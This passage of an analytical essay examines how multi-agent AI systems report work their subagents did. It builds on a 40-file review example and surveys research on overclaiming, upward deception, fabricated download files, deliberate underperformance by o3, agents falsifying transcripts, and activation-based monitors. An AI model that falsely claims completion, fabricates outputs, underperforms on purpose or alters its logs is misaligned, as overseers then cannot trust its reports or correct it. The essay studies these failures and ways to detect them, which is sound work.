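| 31 | Orchestrator | Event 1 | Start C: "Read all 13 files in /billing and report problems" | C started |
| 32 | C | Event 31 | List /billing | 13 file names |
| 33 | C | Event 31 | Read invoice.py | 212 lines |
| 34 | C | Event 31 | Read tax.py | 148 lines |
| 35 | C | Event 31 | Read refund.py | 305 lines |
| 36 | C | Event 31 | Read discount.py | 96 lines |
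| 37 | C | Event 31 | Read currency.py | 187 lines |
| 38 | C | Event 31 | Read export.py | First 200 of 940 lines |
| 39 | C | Event 31 | Return "done" | Sent to orchestrator |
| 40 | Monitor | Standing rule | Flag C's run as short | Sent to dashboard |
| 52 | Orchestrator | Event 1 | Write "all 40 files were reviewed" | Sent to user |

Every entry in C's log refers to event 31 in the orchestrator's log, so an investigator can use that number to connect the two. Without it, the investigator would have to match the logs by their times or wording, which could easily go wrong if several subagents started together with similar assignments.

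Software can sometimes rebuild missing links. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model studies a log's format and infers rules for pairing each assignment with the work that followed, or each tool request with its result. An ordinary program then applies the rules. This is useful for old logs, but a harness that stores the number at the time doesn't have to infer the links. *RAILS* (2026), a proposed protocol for commerce between agents, also gives each run a unique identifier and attaches signatures to each piece of evidence to show who supplied it.

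The extract shows that C had instructions to read 13 files, opened six, and read only part of one of those six. It doesn't show why C stopped, because it has no entries between events 38 and 39.

### Tying a claim to its evidence

Real logs can run to thousands of events, so a reviewer needs a way to find the few that bear on a claim. In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) built a program for this and tried it on OpenAI's Codex. The program runs beside the agent and copies the session's transcript unchanged. Ordinary code then sorts the copy into messages, tool calls, results and other records, and links each one to its place in the original. It also notes entries it doesn't recognise instead of dropping them.

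A language model builds the next layers. It groups the records into units of work, groups those into phases such as inspecting or validating, and draws labelled links between them. For example, a link can mean that a command used or produced a file, that a test checked a change, or that a piece of evidence supports a claim. A reviewer starts at the final claim, follows the links back to the work behind it, and can open the original records at any point.

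In one of the two demonstrations, an agent added a function to NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, and the function passed its tests. The agent then checked how the library's other functions handle missing nodes, changed its own function to handle them, and ran a second set of tests. Its final message reported one passing run. Reviewers could see from the links which test covered which behaviour, and so how much they could conclude from the message.

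The same method, applied to the claim "all 40 files were reviewed", should link it to events for 33 files and find no supporting event for the other seven. But Kim and colleagues give no accuracy figures, and they warn that the layers the model builds can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so a reviewer has more reason to trust the copied records than the links drawn over them.

*Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026) provides some evidence about how reliable such judgements are. An AI agent compared 2,335 written claims with packets of evidence and classified the relation correctly 67.6% of the time, compared with 38.3% for the best method without an agent. It flagged 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contradictory, but also 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence supported. These were factual claims from existing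 fact-checking collections, not reports of an agent's own actions. A checker with similar error rates could help a person decide which claims to examine, but its verdict shouldn't be final, because it would wrongly flag about a third of the claims that the evidence supports.

Narrower questions are easier to answer. Kirgis and colleagues advise investigators to replace open questions such as "did the agent cheat?" with explicit conditions, to confirm that the log contains the information needed to check them, and to compare automated labels with human ones. Investigators can answer "Which of these 40 files appear in a successful read call?" without a language model, but they need written criteria to answer "Did the system review the code properly?", and two careful readers could still apply those criteria differently.

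They also think the standard of proof should depend on the purpose. Someone looking for a rare disaster, such as an agent deleting a database, should worry most about missing a case, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms. Measuring how often agents overclaim requires limiting both missed cases and false alarms.

### Actions in the log, goals outside it

Even a complete trace doesn't contain the system's goal. Kirgis and colleagues argue that logs can still reveal intentions, because models often write out their reasoning before they act. In one example, OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. A log of final answers would not have included this important evidence. But written reasoning is a component's statement about itself, so on the fourth view it is another claim to check,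 and it may not describe what determined o3's answers.

Suppose C had written "the other seven files look like duplicates" just before event 39. An investigator could open the seven files to check whether they were duplicates. Even if they were, C might have stopped after six files anyway.

A defender can reply that the record doesn't have to come from a single run. The experiments proposed under the third view also produce traces, and a pattern across hundreds of traces is better evidence of a goal than any sentence in one trace. This is a good reply, but it makes the goal an investigator's inference from the records, and another investigator could infer a different goal.

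### Finding the component responsible

Engineers often read a trace to find out which component caused a failure, and at which step. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this, using Who&When, their collection of 184 failed runs from 127 systems.

Their definition of the responsible step relies on an imagined correction. Let Z(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace the mistaken action of agent i at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>. The mistake is decisive if

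Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ<sup>(i,t)</sup>) = 0

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest one counts. Three human experts each spent 23 to 31 hours applying the definition to the logs. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled those by discussion, so the answers treated as correct are judgements.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read each log all at once, one step at a time, or by repeatedly choosing the half that contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent most often, in 53.5% of cases. Going step by step was the best way to find the exact step, but it was right only 14.2% of the time. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the step. The methods were more useful across all the failures of one system, where each correctly identified the agent that caused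 the most failures.

Part of the difficulty was in the logs. Who&When contains the agents' outputs but not their full inputs, and Chen and colleagues estimate that developers could not reliably find, from outputs alone, the cause of at least 21% of the failures it records.

Later results are much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, simply prompted newer models, including Anthropic's Opus 5. Deng and colleagues mapped which steps relied on which earlier ones. Their method marks steps that may have broken the task's requirements, traces the effects forward, and then chooses the decisive error.

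| Reader | Failed runs | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Opus 5, simple prompt | Who&When, shorter logs | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Opus 5, simple prompt | Who&When, longer logs | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with a map of dependencies | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| GLM-5.2 with a map of dependencies | Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | 85.4% | 80.3% |

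The last row probably overstates how well the method would do in practice. *ReCast* (2026) reports that Who&When Pro was built by planting a known error in each of thousands of successful runs and keeping the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) tested one method on planted and natural failures in Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system. The method found the right step in 80.9% of the planted failures but only 31.0% of the natural ones. Log length may explain part of the gap, since its accuracy on planted failures fell to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. Guo and colleagues also found that a leftover field in the log identified the planted step in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs. They removed the field before testing, but a reader that could see it might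 score well without understanding the run.

A model's internal activations may also contain more information about a failure than its answers do. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of Qwen 7B, a small open model, as it read the shorter logs. The classifier located the failing step 47.6% of the time, while the model itself answered correctly 14.3% of the time with the best prompt. The classifier had the advantage of training on labelled runs, but the result suggests that better ways of questioning a model could improve its answers.

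The trace shows what happened at each step, but even a perfect reader would need a rule for assigning responsibility, and people have to choose that rule. Under the definition in Who&When, the failure in the 40-file case belongs to C at event 39, because that is the earliest point where a correction would have led to a complete review. Chen and colleagues instead attribute a failure to a later component if its job was to catch the error and it didn't, because the system could still have recovered until then. If the orchestrator's job included checking the subagents' work, this rule puts the failure at the point where it accepted "done". The method in *BLADE* examines each handoff and separates components that introduce errors from those that pass them on, but it counts adopting a claim without verification as introducing an error, so C and the orchestrator could both be at fault. *Dependable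 Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the step where a run first went wrong from the step whose correction would have saved it.

Kirgis and colleagues consider the objection that using language models to read logs brings back the original problem, because someone then has to check the reader. They reply that finding a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps. The results on failure attribution support this reply only for narrow questions. A reader can count the files C opened without assigning fault, but when a client asks which component was at fault, current readers often get the answer wrong.

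### Who should write the log

A record is a good check on a component only if the component couldn't write or edit that record. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the attack on Hugging Face, found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and that some of the activity was missing from the data.

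The usual reply is that the harness should write the log and the agents should have no permission to change it. The systems above already follow the first half. Chen and colleagues left the agents unchanged and placed a program between them and the language models to copy every request and response. Kim and colleagues took their records from the session instead of asking the agent to describe its work.

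But the harness is a component too, so the fourth view may seem to let one component speak for the system after claiming that none does. A defender can answer that the harness produces a log entry as a by-product of passing a call along. The entry doesn't depend on what a model includes in its report, and its errors come from bugs, which engineers can look for and fix. By this reasoning, a record outranks a component's statement because of how it was produced, not which component produced it. A program that printed "40 of 40 reviewed" after counting three "done" messages would be no more reliable than the orchestrator, even though it is ordinary code.

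A log that nobody has altered can still leave things out. Kim and colleagues kept the full transcript partly because their software's automatic triggers might miss some tools. Under *RAILS*, the parties choose which parts of the trace to submit as evidence. Signatures can show who supplied each item, but not that the selection is complete. The vendor in the 40-file case could submit signed logs from A and B and leave out C's.

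A second record from a different system would help with this. If the files sit on a server that keeps its own access log, an investigator can compare its count of reads with the harness's. Reads that appear only in the server's log would mean that the harness's log is incomplete, whether because of a bug or tampering.

The checking code also needs to be checked. The developer who ran the browser tests found five errors in the measurement software. One was in a script meant to test whether a pattern in the failures held. The script could only have reported that the pattern held every time.

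### The 40 files on the fourth view

On this view, the system's account is that the subagents opened 33 of the 40 files and that C returned "done" with seven of its files unopened. The account should include "done" and "all 40" as messages from two components, not as descriptions of the review. The monitor's flag is also only a claim, but the trace supports it.

The 33 files include export.py, but C read only 200 of its 940 lines. If the rule were to count only files that C read in full, the total would be at most 32. A vendor that reports either number should also state the rule.

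The client can't learn from the trace whether the system will read the other seven files tonight. The client still needs a commitment from the vendor or, as on the second view, from a component that can bind the system.

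## What is lost when an orchestrator reports subagents' work

The more often an orchestrator's report disagrees with the trace, the more the first and fourth views differ in practice. The most direct evidence of how often they disagree comes from OverclaimBench, a set of file-review tests that Smyth and colleagues published in September 2026.

### Unfinished reviews reported as finished

OverclaimBench has five scenarios, in which an agent audits a billing service's security, reviews an infrastructure estate's configuration, decides whether a payments service is ready for release, checks mathematical proofs, or turns a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each scenario has between 100 and 519 files that count towards the result, and the agent must deliver a one-page brief. All the files in a scenario fit into the context of every commercial model tested, so these models don't need to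 skip any for lack of room. The prompts don't pressure the agent to hide anything, and they include an instruction to report how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files hasn't fully answered the request.

The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of them (67.9%), the agents failed to open at least one file. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the reports from these runs with the lists of missed files:

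- 409 reports claimed a complete review.
- 213 made no such claim but didn't mention the gap.
- 152 admitted that the review was incomplete.

Smyth and colleagues count both false claims and silence as misleading. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had planted one to four defects in each scenario, such as a fraud alarm whose response was switched off. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 76.8%, but readers of their reports knew the remaining files still needed review.

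Smyth and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that training is partly responsible, because a grader who sees only the final report may reward one that looks complete over one with an acknowledged gap. They note that OpenAI had already trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, after its o3 model made false claims about its own actions. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

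The rates probably don't carry over to all work by agents. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios, and they made them large and scattered the evidence across many files because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results for that model or for Anthropic's models generally. Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The researchers think this could make their rates too low, if models overclaim more when they believe nobody is watching.

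### What changes when subagents do the reading

In these runs the agents decided whether to delegate. Claude Sonnet 5 used subagents in 61 of its 100 runs, while Opus 5 never did. Such differences make it hard to isolate the effect of delegation, so the researchers ran a second experiment with six models and 1,200 new runs. The prompt told the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings in half of the runs, and to do everything itself in the rest. The tasks and files were the same in both halves.

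| Model | Incomplete reviews, working alone | Incomplete reviews, with subagents | Misleading share of these, alone | Misleading share of these, with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74 of 100 | 57 of 100 | 60.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 75.0% | 83.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 64.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 61 of 100 | 22 of 100 | 95.1% | 90.9% |
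| GPT-5.6-terra | 75 of 100 | 64 of 100 | 93.3% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 47 of 100 | 24 of 100 | 95.7% | 100% |
| All six | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 | 80.7% | 93.8% |

Delegation improved the work. The agents read 87.3% of lines on average, up from 67.0%, and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, up from 49.9%. But when a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report hid the gap in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. Some models had very few such reviews. Opus 5 had six, and its reports hid the gap in five of them.

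Delegation had mixed effects on the honesty of reports. Misleading reviews fell from 276 to 183 because far fewer reviews were incomplete. Explicit false claims of a complete review fell from 207 to 98, but silent omissions rose from 69 to 85, and admissions that a review was incomplete fell from 66 to 12.

A client sees only the report, so they need to know how often a report that admits no gaps describes a complete review. If none of the reports on complete reviews mentioned a gap, the rate is about 48% for agents working alone and 69% for agents with subagents. Delegation therefore made such reports more reliable on average, but clients lost nearly all of the warnings that a review was incomplete.

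The warnings may be missing because the gaps were smaller and so easier to overlook. Judging by the averages, an incomplete review left about 23% of the files unopened when the agent worked alone, but only about 8% when it had subagents. Gap size can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the main test, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. Another possibility is that many orchestrators had no way of seeing the gap.

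### Misreporting and relaying

Smyth and colleagues define an overclaim as a claim that contradicts evidence in the agent's own context. This definition works well for an agent that does all its own reading, but in runs with subagents, the contradicting evidence may be in a part of the joined transcript that the orchestrator never saw.

Several different events could lie behind the same false sentence. In each of these versions of the 40-file case, the subagents read 33 files and the orchestrator writes "all 40 files were reviewed":

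| What happened | What the orchestrator could see | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| It never assigned seven of the files | 40 files in the request, 33 in the assignments | Misreported |
| C returned "6 of 13 files read" | C's admission | Misreported |
| C returned "all 13 files read" | C's false claim | Relayed |
| C returned a list of problems and said nothing about coverage | No evidence either way | Added a claim of its own |

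OverclaimBench would give all four cases the same label, although an engineer would have to correct the orchestrator's behaviour in the first two and C's in the third. In the fourth, the engineer could change the assignment to require C to return a list of files.

A researcher could use the stored transcripts to sort the 183 misleading reviews this way, by reading each main agent's transcript without the subagents' logs and checking whether it contained enough to reveal the gap. Until someone does this, the results don't show how often the orchestrator had the information but left the gap out of its report, and how often it lacked the information.

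Combining the transcripts can also make an orchestrator look better informed than it was. Suppose C had read all 13 files and returned only "done". The orchestrator's claim of 40 would then be true, and the benchmark would record a complete review, but the orchestrator would have no more evidence for its claim than in the original case. By Lackey's standard of adequate grounds, a one-word message is weak support for a claim about 13 files.

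### The relaying problem in Opus 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model before release, includes the sentence about Opus 5 relaying subagents' claims without verifying them. That sentence was not in the draft Anthropic's staff wrote. They gave a near-final version of the chapter on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) to another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, along with access to many of the company's internal discussion channels. They asked it to look for misrepresentations and important omissions.

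Mythos 5 judged the draft honest on the whole but found two main shortcomings. First, the draft did not discuss how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents, although internal reports and preliminary measurements suggested that it can pass on their claims without checking them. Mythos 5 recommended that Anthropic acknowledge how little its automated tests covered multi-agent systems. Second, the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them.

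Anthropic called the review "broadly reasonable", published it, and wrote that it planned to include analysis of multi-agent settings in future. This is credible evidence that relaying happens, since the company had no obvious motive to invent it. But the card gives no rate and doesn't describe the measurements. The review may itself have the problem it describes, because Mythos 5 could send out subagents, and the published summary doesn't distinguish their findings from what Mythos 5 read itself.

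Later cards leave the matter unsettled. The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports that the new model is less likely than earlier ones to falsely claim it has completed a task. It also mentions very rare cases in which the model launched subagents with permission checks turned off, but it gives no figure for relayed claims. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz's (2026) commentary on the November card for the next version, lists a part of the alignment chapter under the heading "The Anti-Swarm". The heading suggests a test involving groups of agents, but such a test may not measure whether an orchestrator checks what it passes on.

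### Subagents that hide a failure

An orchestrator can relay a subagent's false claim only if the subagent makes one. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how agents report to the person who gave them a task when something prevents them from doing it. The title borrows from research on human organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from their superiors.

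Their definition compares two judgements of the same run. Let g be the user's goal, τ the full record of the run and R the agent's final report. Φ is 1 if what it is given indicates that the agent achieved the goal, and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

The report indicates success even though the record indicates failure. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies the same behaviour but calls it "completion unfaithfulness", because a record of actions can't reveal what an agent intended.

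Guo, Liu and colleagues gave eleven models 200 tasks with obstacles of five types. GPT-5 judged the reports. An agent that guessed or used a substitute still counted as honest if it disclosed this.

| Obstacle | What the agents did without disclosing it | Average across models |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Answered anyway | 76.4% |
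| The file is unreadable, but a similar file is beside it | Used the other file | 53.6% |
| There is no tool for downloading the document | Did not report the failure | 72.1% |
| The document doesn't exist | Did not report the failure | 60.7% |

In the last two rows, the agents sometimes wrote a document themselves, saved it under the requested name and presented it as the download. They did this in 22.3% of runs where the download tool was missing and 45.0% of runs where the document didn't exist. Models differed widely in how often they hid a failure. When the reading tool was broken, GPT-4.1 did so in 27.5% of runs and Kimi-k2 in 97.5%.

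The superior in these tests is a human user, but the results plausibly apply to subagents too, since an orchestrator that receives only a report is in much the same position as the user. One follow-up test adds to the concern. Many of the tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list. When Guo and colleagues removed that requirement for three of the models, the share of hidden failures fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points. Software that merges the outputs of many subagents often needs them in a fixed format, and if that format has no field for "could not open the file", a subagent has nowhere to report the failure.

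Newer models seem to do better when they run into an obvious obstacle. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks that put pressure on the agent, set in simulated applications such as email and shopping. In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attached label was unreadable. One agent told the user that the label was unreadable. Another wrote its own "return label" file, emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

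An AI judge found deceptive reports in 24.8% of the runs by Gemini 3.1 Pro that it could classify, in 1.7% of those by GPT-6 Astra, and in none of the 472 by Claude Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 misled the reader in 59% of its incomplete file reviews. The two tests' different judges and definitions may explain some of the gap. It is probably also because a failed email produces an error message and an unread file doesn't. A subagent built on such a model might reliably report a broken tool but still stop early, as C did, without saying so.

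### Orchestrators that trust a name

An orchestrator with several subagents also has to decide which to believe. It often sees a label for each one, such as the name of the model behind it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these labels matter.

In each of the 1,890 tasks, an orchestrator directs four subagents and can change files only through them. One subagent has private instructions that make its advice dangerous, while the other three work in the user's interest. The labels identifying the subagents' models are sometimes accurate, sometimes hidden and sometimes false. A false label might present a subagent as a model from the orchestrator's own family when it comes from another developer. The researchers collected 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of orchestrator and harness.

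In one run, a user wanted to free some disk space with an installed cleaning program, which deleted every cache directory. The orchestrator gave the job to a subagent that appeared to belong to its own family but didn't. The subagent that did belong to the family only inspected the program. A third subagent checked the work after the deletion, and the task still ended as a success.

When another subagent's response contradicted the dangerous advice, the orchestrator still acted on that advice in an average of 72.0% of cases, ranging from 48% to 100% across the systems. But such contradictions were fairly rare. When orchestrators could choose how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

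The labels affected which advice the orchestrator received. It received the dangerous response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were accurate and in 74.6% when they were reversed. The labels may not explain all of this difference, because the models behind the subagents change along with the labels in the paper's worked examples.

Consulting every subagent did not ensure that a safer answer was used. When all four subagents had answered and one recommended something dangerous, a safer answer was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

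The harness also determined how much the orchestrator could take into account. The orchestrator could see a safer response in 65.6% of tasks with the OpenCode harness but in only 20.0% with OpenClaw, even when the harness had launched every subagent the orchestrator requested. In that situation, an orchestrator can leave out a subagent's answer because the answer never reached it.

These tests measure whose advice governs the system's actions, which is what matters on the second view. They don't measure whether the final report is accurate, and they involve a subagent deliberately set up to be dangerous. Still, an orchestrator that follows bad advice because of a label may well accept a subagent's report of "all 13 files read" for the same reason.

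### Failures of coordination and checking

No component has to hide anything or trust the wrong source for a report to go wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts read more than 200 records from seven systems in which several agents work together, and from these they developed a list of 14 ways to fail. They call the list MAST, for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, and group its entries under three headings:

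- **Specification issues** (about 42% of the failures they recorded). For example, an agent disobeys its role, loses earlier parts of the conversation or doesn't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents** (about 37%). For example, an agent withholds information, ignores what another agent told it or fails to ask for clarification.
- **Task verification** (about 21%). The system stops too early, or a check is missing, incomplete or wrong.

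Classifying such failures is hard. When three annotators first labelled the same records independently, their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. It rose to 0.88 after they repeatedly revised the definitions. The percentages are also rough, since another diagram in the same version of the paper lists the three groups at 37%, 31% and 31%.

Several of these failures could have led the orchestrator to report "all 40". C may have withheld that it stopped early, the orchestrator may have failed to ask, and nothing checked the total before the report went out. But MAST classifies failed tasks whether the system admits the failure or claims success, so the shares don't measure how often each problem corrupts a report.

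The systems used models from the GPT-4o and Claude 3 era, so current systems may fail less often or in a different mix of ways. Cemri and colleagues predicted that better models would not be enough, because a badly designed organisation can fail even when its members are capable. OverclaimBench gives this some support, because delegation still removed most of the admissions in its tests of models about two years newer.

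### Remedies and where they apply

The simplest remedy is to ask for honesty. When Guo, Liu and colleagues added instructions not to guess and to report anything unusual, hidden failures fell from 63.8% to 25.0% for one model, from 77.5% to 30.0% for another and from 83.3% to 50.0% for a third.

The conference version of *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) added a test of a dedicated tool for reporting failure. The reporting tool cut hidden failures from 92.5% to 25.0% when the reading tool was broken, but only from 97.5% to 87.5% when the download tool was missing. The agents had a second task after the download, and the original study had found that a follow-up task makes them more likely to skip over the failure. Subagents with several steps in one assignment might also skip over failures.

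MCAIR, which Xu, Song and colleagues published in October 2026, looks for signs of a false report inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, its internal activations. MCAIR takes these from three parts of a run and joins them into one list:

z = [h<sub>1</sub>; m; h<sub>T</sub>]

Here h<sub>1</sub> comes from the first step, when the model has just received the task, and h<sub>T</sub> comes from the last, when it writes its report. The term m is an average over the two or three steps before the report, weighted toward later steps. A simple classifier turns z into a risk between 0 and 1. During a run, the current step takes the place of h<sub>T</sub>, so MCAIR can estimate the risk before the report is written.

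If the risk exceeds 0.5, the software interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether the evidence collected supports its progress, whether any tool failed and whether it has to disclose a substitute source. The software checks again just before the report goes out. The table shows the share of runs with an unfaithful report, with and without MCAIR.

| Model and prompt | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
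|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B, neutral prompt | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B, prompt asking for honesty | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, neutral prompt | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt asking for honesty | 33.1% | 9.8% |

Across all the conditions that Xu and colleagues tested, including a prompt that pressed the agent not to give up, the average reduction was 40.6 percentage points. Both checks contributed. For Gemma, removing the check before the report raised the rate of unfaithful reports from 17.2% to 35.7%.

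These are small open models working alone, mostly on tasks from the study of upward deception. MCAIR also needs the model's activations, which a business that rents a commercial model over the internet normally can't see. Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this by replaying other models' transcripts through an open model and examining that model's activations. Their classifier separated false statements from honest ones very well on average. But at a threshold that raised false alarms on only 1% of ordinary turns, it caught just 18.9% of the runs with false statements.

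In a compound system, it matters which component the classifier monitors. C's context shows that seven files are still unopened, so a check on C could detect a conflict with its report. The orchestrator's context contains an assignment and the word "done", which do not conflict. If MCAIR works by detecting conflicts between a model's context and what it is about to report, it would probably miss a false claim that the orchestrator relays in good faith. Asking the orchestrator to review its evidence would not help much either, unless it could also open C's transcript.

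Other remedies aim to change which subagents the orchestrator trusts. Mao and colleagues tested three of them with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3. Hiding the subagents' names improved 20 of the 24 results they compared, although the rate of harmful outcomes rose slightly in two of the three harnesses. Proving that the names were genuine made harmful outcomes more common in all three, apparently because it made the dangerous subagent's label more convincing. Requiring a check before any action helped with OpenCode but made most results worse with OpenClaw, where few of the safer responses reached the orchestrator. It also increased the time per task with OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

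Cemri and colleagues tried better role descriptions and a different arrangement of agents. One system, ChatDev, improved by 15.6%, which they considered too little to make it reliable.

### Consequences for the appointed reporter and the record

In the experiment that required subagents, 183 of the 600 reports misled the reader about coverage. On the first view, the vendor is accountable for each of them. But a client who consulted only the appointed reporter on these tasks would have been misled about three times in ten, almost never with a warning in the report.

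The results make the duty to find out much more important to the first view, because training an orchestrator to be honest can't restore an admission if the orchestrator doesn't know there is anything to admit. The duty has to extend to the subagents, which need a way to report failure. A list of opened files from C would still be C's own unverified report, which is a reason to prefer a count from the harness.

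The evidence favours the fourth view on questions of coverage. The trace revealed every gap in OverclaimBench, though partly by definition, because the researchers used it to decide what counted as a gap. The trace would also show that an agent had written a file it claimed to have downloaded, which a check of the final state could miss if it only looked for a file with the right name.

The record is a weaker guide to whether the agents reviewed the files properly. Agents that opened every file still missed about a third of the planted defects, sometimes after reading the evidence. In one follow-up test, Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a faulty proof. In some runs, the model approved the proof and claimed to have checked it line by line, but it had restated the faulty step correctly without saying so. A trace of such a run would show that the model received the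 whole file, but an investigator would have to read the proof to discover that the approval was wrong.

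## What the speaking component cannot know about the rest of the system

An orchestrator exchanges messages with its subagents, but other parts of a compound system can change an answer without sending the speaking component anything. Its report may therefore leave those parts out or describe them incorrectly.

The second question on which the four views differ is whether the speaker has special access to the system, meaning a way of finding things out about it that outsiders lack. Special access differs from the first-person authority that the second view relies on. That authority comes from being able to settle a matter by deciding it, and nobody can settle which model wrote a sentence that way. One test for special access is to give an outsider all the text that the speaker received. If the speaker still describes the system more accurately than the outsider does, it has special access.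 Otherwise, it has only the access that any reader of that text would have.

### Parts that send the speaker nothing

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it appeared in ChatGPT under one name, but the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The router considered the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and requests such as "think hard about this". Smaller versions of both models took over when a user reached a usage limit. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whose laboratory studies routing, told Fortune (2025) that he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, but he couldn't confirm it. A model that received one part would have no obvious way to tell that the query had been split.

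Later in 2025, OpenAI tested a second router, for safety. The Decoder reported that it moved single messages on sensitive or emotional topics to a stricter model, and that users found out only if they asked. One user suggested in a technical review that questions about the model's own persona or awareness also triggered the switch. If so, asking the system about itself could change which model answered. The new model could name itself correctly if OpenAI had put its name in its context. But it would receive the earlier replies only as text, which might not show that another model wrote them.

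A hidden component may also write what looks like the speaker's reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the company never returns the raw reasoning those two models write before answering. Developers get no reasoning by default, but they can ask for a summary. Anthropic's documentation on extended thinking adds that a different model writes the summaries, and that the model that did the reasoning doesn't see them.

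Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork*, a guide to the company's tool for office work, suggests that users who doubt a result expand Claude's thinking or ask "Where did this figure come from?" But with Fable 5, the expanded text can presumably be only a summary, and the model that is running when the user asks may not be the one that produced the figure.

Some hidden components can observe the speaking component much more closely than it can observe them. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes on anything it flags. Opus 5 cannot inspect the probe in the same way, and can describe it only if someone has supplied that information.

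### Claude Fable 5 and its replacement

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights (the numbers set during training) as Claude Mythos 5, which only approved organisations could use, but has more safeguards. In the launch announcement, Anthropic describes classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the software would tell users each time it did.

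According to the company's explanation, quoted by Constellation Research, a notice tells users about the switch, a label on the response names the model that wrote it, and the conversation stays on Opus unless the user switches back. Fable 5 doesn't answer the blocked request, and Opus 4.8 starts from a conversation that another model began. The harness carries out the switch, so it provides the most reliable statement about it.

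In the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic explains that its apps switch models automatically, while its developer interface blocks the request by default and returns a reason. Developers can choose to have another model answer, and the response then records the switch. A business could build a product this way and never show customers that record. Its chatbot might then tell them that Fable 5 wrote everything, without any component having lied.

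Fallback can also be much more common in some kinds of work. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's runs triggered a safety refusal, and Opus 4.8 completed the rest of each of those runs.

| System tested | Average score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 as its fallback | 84.3% |
| Opus 4.8 alone | 82.7% |

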